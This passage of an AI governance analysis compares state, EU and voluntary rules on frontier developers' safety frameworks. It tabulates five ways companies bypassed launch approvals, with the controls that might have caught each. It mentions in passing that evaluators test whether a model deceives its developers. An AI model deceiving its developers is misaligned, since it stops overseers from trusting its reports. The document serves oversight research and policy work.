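New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach and also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. The audits could be the most useful addition for approvals if auditors compare launches with decision records, but they would be much less useful if auditors only confirm that a framework exists.

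Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A signatory could also set up a committee that only advises, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee did when it began. OpenAI presents its four agreements with evaluators as supporting its commitments under the Accord. Testing whether a model deceives its developers is valuable, but it won't show whether the company followed its approval rules.

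Companies that sign the EU code must follow their published frameworks, as must large developers in California and, from January, New York. Smaller frontier developers in California must release a transparency report with each new model but do not need to have a framework. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking the promise they made under the Accord.

### Which means would have caught which bypass

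The table applies these means to the five forms of bypass.

| Form of bypass | What would probably have caught it | What could have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody submitted the launch (GPT-4 on Bing in India) | A lock on Microsoft's release system; an audit comparing access logs with approvals | A lock covering only OpenAI's own products |
| Somebody claimed an exemption (GPT-4 Turbo) | A lock that accepts exemptions only from a named panel; an employee who asks for the record | An evaluator who cannot see legal advice |
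| Somebody falsely reported approval (GPT-4 features) | Decisions sent straight from the reviewers to the directors | A lock on launches, since the false report concerned what the directors believed |
| The decision was still pending (Axon's drone) | A rule that announcements need approval too | A lock on launches, since Axon only announced the product |
| The deadline left no room to refuse (GPT-4o) | A minimum review period; private interviews with the testers | An audit that checks only for signatures |

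Even if the American laws had been in force, they would have had limited effect in the first three cases. All three concerned the DSB, and a duty to follow a published framework covers only what the framework contains. Neither of OpenAI's current frameworks mentions the DSB, so if OpenAI launched a model without the DSB's clearance, it might break its agreement with Microsoft without breaching SB 53. Under these laws, an approval rule has legal force only if the company puts it in its framework, so a company that wants flexibility can leave it out.

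A hurried review, like that of GPT-4o, is the hardest problem for a lock to prevent, but Calder could set its lock to reject any approval signed fewer than ten working days after the reviewers received the full file. The reviewers would have to decide when the file was complete, because otherwise the product team could start the ten days by sending an incomplete one. Private interviews with staff would also help, and METR proposed in October that developers allow evaluators to hold them. Evaluators could start with a tester who was trying to finish the safety tests in the week of a launch party.
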